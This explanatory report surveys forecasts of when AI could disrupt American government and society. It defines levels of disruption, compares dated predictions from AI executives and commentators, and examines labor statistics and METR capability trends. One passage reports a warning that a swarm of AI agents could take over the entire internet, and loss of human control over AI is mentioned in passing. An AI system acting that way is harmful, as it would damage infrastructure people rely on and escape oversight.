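# When AI could radically disrupt American government and social stability: years or decades?

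## What would count as disruption, and what a date for it must include

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) could radically disrupt American government and social stability range from months to several decades, and some forecasters expect no breakdown at all. Most of these forecasts start with the economy. AI takes over paid work, many workers are displaced (they lose their jobs or never get a first one), and the political system either absorbs the shock or doesn't. On the short-horizon view, this leads to a breakdown within about ten years, while on the long-horizon view the effects unfold over several decades, which leaves time to adapt.

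Some of that spread is real disagreement about how fast economies and governments move, but much of it comes from people attaching dates to different events. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, expect the economic impact of AI to take decades. Both forecasts could come true, because voters can turn against a technology long before it transforms the economy. Neither is a forecast that the government will break down.

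### Three levels of disruption

People use "disruption" for anything from incumbents losing many seats in an election to a coup. The scale below has three levels, and in this report "radical disruption" means Level 2 or Level 3.

| Level | What happens | Markers an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political backlash | Voters and organized groups turn against AI or its backers, and elections, courts and laws handle the conflict | Incumbents lose seats over AI; voters block data centers; legislatures pass restrictions; large, mostly peaceful strikes and protests |
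| 2. Breakdown of order or services | Mass unrest persists despite the police response, or government stops performing a basic function | Months of unrest in many states, with deaths and repeated troop deployments; weeks in which government cannot pay benefits, collect taxes or run courts |
| 3. Constitutional breakdown | The rules for who holds power stop working | Officials cancel an election or overturn its result by force; the executive defies final court rulings and nobody can stop it; a state secedes |

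The cutoffs ("months", "many states") are judgment calls. Researchers who study state failure have had to draw similar lines. The Political Instability Task Force's *Problem Set Codebook* (2018), the coding manual of a US government-funded research group, scores ethnic and revolutionary wars from 0 to 4 on the number of fighters, the yearly deaths and the share of the country affected. It scores regime changes separately for the failure of state authority and the collapse of democratic institutions. That separation makes sense because a government can keep order while it dismantles a democracy, which also means that a country can reach Level 3 without passing through Level 2.

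Well-known American crises rank lower on this scale than their reputation might suggest. In the early 1930s about a quarter of the labor force was unemployed, but the country still changed course through an election and the New Deal laws, so the decade was mostly Level 1, with local periods of Level 2 during violent strikes and farm revolts. In 1968 riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., and federal troops entered Washington, Chicago and Baltimore. That unrest reached Level 2 in intensity but not in duration. The protests of 2020 after the police killing of George Floyd drew millions of people, most of them peaceful, and government kept running, so they rank high on Level 1, with nights of Level 2 in some cities. On January 6, 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying a presidential election, an attempt at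 Level 3 that failed before the next morning. Nothing since the Civil War, including the worst job losses in American history, has caused a sustained Level 2 or a completed Level 3 across the whole country, so anyone who predicts radical disruption is predicting a break from that record.

The baseline for measuring disruption is also changing for reasons that have little to do with AI. The United States is no longer classed as a liberal democracy in the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, an annual rating of the world's political systems, after holding that status for over 50 years. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional law, V-Dem still counts the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, but one that has lost its strong checks and balances. The commentary attributes this loss to executive overreach in the second Trump administration.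 By the markers above, the change is a move toward Level 3 but does not reach it. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would weaken American institutions by 2026 could now cite the V-Dem rating as evidence that they were right. A date for AI-driven disruption therefore needs an explanation of how to distinguish AI's effects from those of other causes.

### The chain behind a date

Almost every predicted date for economic disruption depends on a sequence of five steps: capability, adoption, displacement, political reaction and government response. Insurance claims are a convenient example.

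1. **Capability.** Some AI system can process a routine claim from start to finish.
2. **Adoption.** Insurers buy the system, connect it to their records, rewrite their procedures and satisfy their regulators.
3. **Displacement.** They cut staff or stop hiring. (They might instead keep the staff and settle claims faster.)
4. **Political reaction.** Former claims workers, graduates who expected those jobs and people who fear they are next change their votes, strike or take to the streets.
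5. **Government response.** Congress, the states and federal agencies extend benefits, raise taxes or restrict the technology, and this calms the conflict or comes too late.

Each link takes time and can fail. The system may work in a demonstration but make expensive mistakes on real claims. The laid-off workers may find similar jobs across town, or they may blame immigration or the president instead of AI. The last link is the government's response, which must fail for the disruption to be radical. Because delays add up and probabilities multiply, a forecaster can find each step quite likely and still end up with a late date or a small chance of disruption.

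The delays also have a minimum length that technology can't reduce. The political lag, the time between an economic shock and its effect on votes, unrest or institutions, depends partly on the election calendar. Workers who lose their jobs in early 2027 cannot vote in a federal general election until November 2028. But they can protest the next day, so the lag for unrest can be much shorter than the lag for legislation. This difference is one reason to take fast scenarios seriously.

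Some routes to disruption skip links in the chain, and political reaction has in one respect already come before displacement. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centers went against development. It also cites an outlook in which Goldman Sachs economists say that an AI-driven wave of layoffs has yet to materialize. The votes are good evidence that Level 1 can be reached before mass layoffs happen, but they don't tell us much about how people would react to actual mass layoffs, because the opposition stems partly from electricity and water use as well as fear of job loss.

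AI could also cause disruption without going through the job market. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, describe how agencies could receive more AI-written submissions than they can read and decide on, even if each one is honest and harmless. None of their mechanisms requires fully automating anyone's work. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry about the balance between liberty and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce law and deliver services. They argue that advanced AI could give the state overwhelming powers of surveillance, or leave it with less legitimacy than private actors who use the technology better. In the default scenario of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, slower governments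 fragment or shrink to a few core functions, which could meet the markers for Level 2 even without riots.

AI-assisted coups, loss of human control over AI systems, and war could also cause disruption, but they are outside the question considered here. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could make war between great powers more likely.

### Capability, deployment and transformation run on different clocks

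Most of the confusion over dates comes from the first links of the chain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organization RAND, sorts forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what they predict: capability, deployment or transformation. It defines AGI roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Capability begins when the first such system exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when widely used products and workflows include it. Transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labor markets or national security at a significant scale.

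Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labor impact until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from precedents such as the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. Firms have to turn a model into useful products, train people to use them and reorganize work around them, and someone has to settle the laws and norms. In their view, no level of capability makes these steps happen suddenly. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method, an AI code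 editor is a product, and individuals building simple apps with it are early adopters. More recently, Platformer's *AI as Normal Technology, revisited* reported that the two still expect transformation to take decades, but asked whether it has already arrived.

The counterargument is that AI could spread faster than electricity did because software needs no new wiring. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, for instance by adapting itself to each company's way of working. The second point is stronger, because user counts are a poor measure of displacement when a worker can open an account for free but an insurer must spend a great deal to reorganize a claims department. If AI can do the reorganizing as well, the slow spread of electricity is much weaker evidence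 that AI will spread slowly. Capability and deployment would also not be independent, since faster progress in capability could speed up deployment.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers deserves less weight than it gets as evidence of a gap between AI capability and deployment. The median respondent put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but on the full automation of labor only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. Yet respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The 69-year difference probably reflects the wording more than any considered view about deployment.

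### What the labor statistics count

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, as distinct from its invention. Exposure is a different quantity, and readers often mistake it for a forecast of job losses. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, treat a task as exposed if an AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system can manage this directly, 0 if it can't, and usually ½ if it would take further software, integration or image understanding. The exposure of an occupation *k* is then the average score of its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each one takes:

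$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

where π is the time share of task *i* and β its score. Imagine an office job with 40% of its time in directly exposed tasks, 40% in tasks that need extra software and 20% in tasks AI can't speed up. Its exposure is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A researcher who gives no credit for software that doesn't exist yet gets 0.4, and one who gives full credit gets 0.8. No data can settle which is right. Mouchel and colleagues find that this one choice decides whether their index yields more or fewer exposed workers than the leading benchmark, which dates from 2023.

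None of these numbers is the share of jobs that will disappear. The 2023 benchmark gives general pediatricians an exposure of 48%, but that doesn't mean half of them are about to lose their jobs. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites a finding that 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks are exposed, which is not a forecast of job losses either. Actual use is much narrower. Of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to usage data for Anthropic's Claude models, only 7.6% showed use above the data's reporting threshold, although people may do some of the others with different tools.

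Job loss shows up in official statistics, but not always in the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* explains the terms used in the government's monthly household survey. The labor force is everyone aged 16 or over who is working or actively looking for work, except the military and people in institutions such as prisons. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. The labor force participation rate is the share of the adult population in the labor force.

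To count as unemployed, a person must be available for work and must have made at least one active effort to find it in the past four weeks, unless they are waiting for recall from a temporary layoff. Reading job postings or taking a training course doesn't count as an active effort. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed.

A forecast that uses only the headline unemployment rate as its warning sign could miss a good part of the damage from AI, because that rate leaves out people without jobs who aren't looking for one. In a town of 100 adults where 60 work and 3 are looking for work, unemployment is 3 out of 63, or 4.8%. If AI eliminates three jobs and those three people look for new ones, unemployment doubles to 9.5%. If they give up, or go back to school without looking, it rises only to 5.0%, and the loss appears instead as a fall in labor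 force participation from 63% to 60%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes broader rates that include discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they won't find one.

### "AI by 2028" and "instability by 2028"

A company could easily build human-level AI in 2028 without causing instability that year. For instability to follow that quickly, insurers, banks and law firms would have to adopt the AI, cut staff and set off mass unrest within months, and government would have to fail to contain that unrest.

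Instability could also come by 2028 without human-level AI. As firms learn to use existing systems, those systems might displace enough workers to cause it, or AI might cause it in one of the ways that don't involve job losses.

McGuire's forecast shows how a date for AI capability can turn into a political one. McGuire starts from two studies in which the capabilities of leading models double about every four months, and calculates that by the 2028 election the best models will be 250 times as capable as those at the time of writing, which takes eight doublings, or a little under three years. The political conclusion also assumes that the resulting disruptions will have become personal to voters by then. That may well be true, given how the data-center measures fared, but it can't be derived from any doubling rate.

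Statements from Anthropic show that AI capability and job displacement can advance at different speeds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and has warned of heavy white-collar job losses. In July 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market. His assessment doesn't refute Amodei on capability or rule out later job losses, but it does mean that displacement was well behind capability in mid-2026.

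Toner (2026) advises people who expect AGI to change everything to name the specific milestone they think will trigger the change and explain why. Forecasts of instability would benefit from doing the same. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might predict that AI agents will do most routine office work at large firms by 2029, unemployment will pass 10% within two years, Congress will fail to extend benefits, and Level 2 unrest will follow by 2032, and give the whole sequence a one-in-twenty chance. An observer could check each step as its date came up and tell afterwards which one had failed.

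## Dated predictions, from months to decades

Most of the best-known predictions about AI and work give a date for only one step, usually an advance in what AI can do or a number of job losses, and don't say when political effects would follow.

### Office tasks within 18 months

One of the earliest-dated predictions comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, he discussed the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. He predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

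Suleyman was talking about tasks, but much of the coverage was about jobs. Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates would lose their job prospects within 18 months. A sceptical commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reported him as predicting that AI would completely absorb office workers' jobs within 12 to 18 months. Some months later he explained on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that AI would take over tasks, not whole jobs. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* and Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* treated this as a reversal.

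He did retreat, but on a different point from the one in those headlines. In February he expected full automation of most professional tasks. By the *Decoder* interview he was describing smaller office duties that would "increasingly become digitized, automated", a prediction with no deadline. He may always have expected unemployment to take longer. In a November 2025 podcast interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he discussed structural unemployment by 2050, meaning joblessness that persists because people's skills no longer match the available jobs.

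### Jobs within five years

Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult. In *The End of the Office*, a February 2026 blog post, he predicts that automation will put "millions of white-collar workers" out of work within 12 to 18 months, the same window as Suleyman's. He also expects the country's roughly 70 million white-collar jobs to shrink by 20 to 50% in "the next several years".

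That would be 14 to 35 million jobs. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so if everyone affected stayed out of work and kept looking, unemployment would rise from a little over 4% to between 12% and 25%. The upper figure matches the worst of the Great Depression. Yang's main evidence is an argument that once one company cuts staff, investors punish competitors that don't, and an anecdote from an unnamed technology executive. The executive told him that one company was cutting 15% of its staff and would probably cut another 20% in two years and 20% more two years after that. Together, those cuts would reduce the company's staff by 46% over four years, which is close to the top of Yang's range but reflects only one company's plans.

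Dario Amodei's best-known forecast dates from May 2025. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the Anthropic chief executive warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. (How the forecast compares with the data so far is a matter for the labor statistics.)

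Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not necessarily raise unemployment to the range Amodei predicts. If a quarter of Yang's 70 million white-collar jobs are entry-level, which is a guess, half of those is nearly 9 million jobs. Losing them would raise unemployment to a bit over 9%, just short of Amodei's lower bound. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would have to displace about 27 million people, so job losses would have to spread to experienced staff or beyond office work.

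Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), is mostly about capability. It defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. Amodei writes that it could be one to two years away or "considerably further out", and that he doesn't mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". Lichtenberg recounts that the essay also describes AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

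By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. At a press event with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, he cited the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. If AI automates 90% of a job, he argued, people do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, also reported his caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and so could cause a "big disruption".

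He was gloomier again in June, when he wrote of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" but gave no date. *Anthropic's Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026) quotes the essay, which Business Today's *'We should do everything we can to prevent it'* (2026) identifies as "Policy on the AI Exponential". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) is more guarded, saying that some displacement may be intrinsic to the technology, "though we cannot say how much". The company's proposals are conditional. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts expanded unemployment insurance first in a "10% scenario" and treats unprecedented unemployment as a separate case. The 10% figure was the lower end of a forecast in 2025, but here it is a contingency to plan for.

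His nearest-term warning is about cyberattacks, not employment. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes his September 2026 worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. According to the headline, something terrifying could happen "in a matter of months", which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of imminent economic collapse.

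### Who has dated the unrest?

News reports and social media often credit Elon Musk with a forecast of three to seven difficult years, but the number came from Peter Diamandis, who interviewed him on the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026. According to the transcript, which is available on The Singju Post, Diamandis asked how to get a "universal high income" instead of social unrest, and Musk replied that there would be both: "That's my prediction." When Diamandis later mentioned his concern about "the next three to seven years", Musk answered, "Yes. The transition will be bumpy," and predicted "radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity simultaneously". Musk therefore accepted a range of roughly 2029 to 2033 in conversation but didn't derive it himself.

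He also did not say how bad the unrest would be. His prediction could mean large protests (Level 1) or months of violence. His explanation differs from Yang's too. He expects the speed of change to frighten people and leave them without a sense of purpose, even as goods become very cheap. "Nobody's going to starve," he told Diamandis. If he is right about that, one of the usual reasons to expect severe unrest would no longer apply.

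At Davos later that month, according to PPC Land, Musk said he expected AI to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (Rogelberg, 2025) covers a longer forecast he made in November 2025. On his timetable, the unrest would come years before most people could stop working.

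Yang has been predicting unrest for longer. In 2018 he told the *New York Times* that a technological shift could provoke "riots in the street", according to Market Realist's *Andrew Yang predicts millions of Americans could lose their jobs*. No riots over automation followed. In the 2026 post he calls the anger of educated people who lose their jobs "an ingredient for revolt", but gives no date. A month later he gave Diamandis a rough sequence, reproduced in Basic Income Earth Network's *Peter Diamandis promotes Andrew Yang, UBI, and Scott Santens*. It begins with a "brutal 1-3 year window" in which people need a basic income, followed by three to eight years to build universal basic services. The sequence covers hardship and policy, and at most implies unrest.

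Amodei told Axios that the balance of power in a democracy depends on ordinary people "having leverage through creating economic value", and that things become "kind of scary" without it. Losing that leverage could lead to Level 3, but he gave no year. In the same article, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, predicted that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. That is a Level 1 prediction, like McGuire's similar forecast.

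### Decades

People who argue for longer horizons are, if anything, vaguer about dates. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, don't name a decade. Two technology executives gave Platformer reasons for delay. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human labor will resist automation, and Google's James Manyika said that technology has been better at automating tasks than jobs. Unusually, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has sketched a timeline for institutional change, which runs to 2040.

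| Speaker and date | Prediction | What it dates | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any individual human | Capability | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most tasks in computer-based office work | Tasks | February–August 2027 |
| Yang, February 2026 | Millions of white-collar workers lose their jobs | Jobs | February–August 2027 |
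| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | Capability for cyberattacks | March–September 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI could exist | Capability | January 2027–January 2028, possibly much later |
| Bannon, May 2025 | AI job losses are a major campaign issue | Political backlash | November 2028 |
| Yang, March 2026 | A "brutal" period in which people need a basic income | Hardship | March 2027–March 2029 |
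| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone; 10–20% unemployment | Jobs | May 2026–May 2030 |
| Musk, January 2026 | Social unrest alongside high incomes (the host's time range) | Unrest of unstated severity | 2029–2033 |
| Musk, November 2025 | Work becomes optional | Jobs | 2035–2045 |
| Yang, February 2026 | White-collar jobs shrink by 20–50% | Jobs | "Several years" |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Economic impact | "Decades" |

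Only one of these twelve predictions gives a date for unrest, and none gives a date for regime change or for a government ceasing to function. Anyone who cites Suleyman or Amodei as evidence that American society could break down by 2028 is supplying the last two or three steps of the argument themselves.

Several short forecasts expire in 2027, so they will soon look right or wrong. A forecast of "decades" can't be tested until the 2040s, so for the next few years it will look good whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound.

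### The argument behind the short dates

None of these speakers sets out the whole case for early disruption, but one can assemble it from what they say:

1. AI improves substantially within months.
2. It can substitute for people in many kinds of cognitive work at once.
3. The people it displaces have political influence.
4. Institutions adapt more slowly than the technology.
5. American politics is already strained, so it has less room to absorb a shock.

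The first premise is well supported. Amodei bases it on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training. In September 2026 he wrote that progress had become "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still expect a slow transition.

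Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. When machines took over one kind of work in the past, people moved into another. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, summarizes Amodei's reply that AI is entering all the neighboring fields at the same time, and that it can also do the new jobs that would normally appear, since they are cognitive work too. AI is also improving from mediocre to very strong, first in programming and now in other office work. So the people at risk may be those below a certain level of general skill, whatever their profession, and retraining in a different field wouldn't help them much.

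The Jevons paradox is the main objection, and a small calculation shows how much it depends on customers. Suppose AI makes lawyers ten times as productive and the price of legal work falls to a tenth. Let η be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If η is constant, the amount of legal work people buy grows by a factor of 10 to the power η, while each lawyer does ten times as much. Employment therefore changes by the ratio

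$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = 10^{\,\eta - 1}$$

With η = 1, the number of lawyers stays the same. With η = 1.2 it grows by about 58%, and with η = 0.5 it falls by about 68%. The Jevons paradox is a good reply for services that people would buy much more of if they were cheap, but a poor one for services like payroll processing, since a company needs only so much payroll. Even where the paradox holds, demand takes time to grow, so layoffs could come first.

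Musk gives a different reason to doubt his own side's predictions. He told Diamandis that AI could probably already do at least half of white-collar jobs, but that "there's a lot of inertia" and people keep working as before until a competitor that relies more on AI forces them to change.

Yang's and Amodei's views conflict on the third premise. Yang thinks displaced professionals will be dangerous to the existing order because they are educated and believe they deserve better. Many also own homes in wealthy suburbs and pay the taxes that fund city services. Amodei fears that people who no longer produce anything of economic value will lose their power. Perhaps both are right at different times. In the first year, a laid-off accountant still has a vote, savings and a professional network. But the savings run out, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs isn't much of a threat. If so,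 the premise supports predictions of an early backlash better than predictions of a later breakdown.

On the fourth premise, Musk says AI is moving ten times as fast as government, "maybe more". Dimon gave a more informative example at the event with Amodei. He said American assistance for workers who lost their jobs to trade failed after NAFTA because the benefits were too hard to get. But Musk also pointed out that government can send people money, as it did during the pandemic. A large part of the dispute is whether the things government can do quickly would be enough.

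Few of these speakers defend the fifth premise. Yang mentions that young people are moving left and that socialism is becoming more popular among Democrats, but these are ordinary political changes. V-Dem's downgrade of the United States is better evidence. It shows that the system has weakened, though it doesn't measure how large a shock would break it.

Even if all five premises hold, radical disruption follows only if government also fails to contain the unrest. The speakers predict only job losses or "revolt", so they don't have to argue that government would fail.

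### How common is this reasoning?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer a partial answer in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used several language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. For each conclusion, the models extracted the supporting premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

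On a show full of people who take AI seriously, only 36 of the 120 conclusions about employment (30%) were pessimistic, while 66 were optimistic and 18 neutral. Some pessimists expected the gains to go to a few people. Others expected a sharper break because AI extends automation to cognition itself, which is essentially the second premise. The most common optimistic argument, made by 17 speakers, was that automating routine tasks moves people into better work.

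Koçak and colleagues also looked for where opposing arguments first diverge. Of these root disagreements about employment, 47.8% were over forecasts, 37.8% over causal claims and only 7.5% over current facts. In one comparison, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that machines will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the displacement will correct itself. Dalio wants government to treat the displacement as an emergency.

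The study covers only one podcast, whose guests lean heavily toward technology and science. It counted conclusions rather than people, some of the interviews predate ChatGPT by years, and someone pessimistic about jobs may not expect political breakdown. The study does show that those who expect disruption soon and those who expect it later mostly agree about the present. They disagree about whether the history of technology and employment is still a guide, so someone who expects it to stop being one in 2028 won't change their mind because unemployment is flat in 2026.

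### Incentives to exaggerate, and to play it down

Most of the people who give short dates also sell AI. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, observes that dramatic statements about AI's effect on jobs may help justify the companies' valuations. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant to the offices whose work Suleyman expects AI to automate, and The Decoder notes that it has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's companies build AI models and humanoid robots, and SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 took his net worth past $1.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Yang does not sell AI, but he has argued for a basic income for years, and his post ends by promoting his book tour and phone service.

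Amodei answers the charge that he is "just hyping it up" by saying that sceptics should ask what happens if the warnings are right. He has also suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and he told Axios that this was obviously not in his economic interest. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reported an initial $200 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic effects. Proposals that would cost his company money make his sincerity more plausible but not certain, because 3% of revenue is a small expense if the same warnings help convince customers and investors that the product can replace staff.

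AI executives also face growing pressure to soften their warnings. Axios reported in 2025 that other AI executives shared Amodei's fear in private, and that chief executives were afraid to talk about it. In April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called some of the industry's talk "not necessarily responsible" and urged it to explain the benefits. When Amodei turned to Jevons in May, Lichtenberg suggested that new evidence might have changed his mind, or that the "bloodbath" language might have become too damaging for a company with a Pentagon lawsuit and difficult regulators. Amodei's return to a darker message in a June essay is some evidence against the second explanation, though the essay also promoted a set of policies.

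People who expect a slow transition have interests too. Levie's company sells software for human office workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have built a newsletter around the idea that AI is a normal technology. Subtracting the same number of years from every forecast won't correct for bias, because bias can push forecasts in either direction and can change within a month.

How much weight to give a prediction depends on what the speaker is in a position to know. Executives at AI companies see unreleased models months before the public does, so their dates for new AI capabilities deserve attention, even allowing for salesmanship. They know less about how quickly an insurer or a law firm will reorganize, and they have no special knowledge of how voters, the police or Congress will behave.

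## How long it takes for capable AI to displace many workers

The delay between capable AI and mass job loss depends on what AI can do and how much paid work people hand over to it. Cost and reliability connect the two, since an insurer won't hand its claims to a system that gets one in five wrong or costs more than a clerk. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and other experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and told them to count a capability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do. By that standard, AI can achieve a capability well after it is first demonstrated publicly.

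### How METR measures capability

The best-known capability clock comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff give an AI agent more than a hundred self-contained tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and score the results automatically. METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time *T*:

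$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log T)}}$$

Here *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *T* at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's working time. When agents finish a task, they are usually several times faster than a person would be. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can tell these tasks apart could give the agent the ones it always completes. The professionals in the comparison don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An experienced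 employee might need much less time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. The commonly cited doubling time of four months is close to the 131-day estimate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

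Even people close to the data have underestimated how fast AI is improving. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can finish measured by how long they take a person, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

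### The trend to November 2028

If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d}$$

Take 40 hours, one working week, as the horizon in November 2026. The next presidential election is 24 months later. With a doubling every four months, that is enough time for six doublings, so the horizon grows to 40 × 64 = 2,560 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is a project of about 15 months. Other doubling times give very different answers:

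| Doubling time | Growth by November 2028 | Horizon | Length in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR's trend for 2019–2025) | 13-fold | 530 hours | About 3 months |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 2,560 hours | About 15 months |
| 3.6 months (Faisal's figure for late 2026) | 102-fold | 4,060 hours | About 2 years |
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | About 300-fold | About 12,000 hours | About 6 years |

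Errors in the starting time horizon affect predicted dates less than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the error moves a predicted date by only about five months.

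It's less clear that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks get barely harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range the relationship is close to linear, which suggests that recent doublings have been about equally hard. But the table depends on tasks that take months or years, and the data include none.

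METR's standard tasks also have answers that a program can check, unlike much office work. Developers find it harder to train models on work where success is vague or slow to confirm. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

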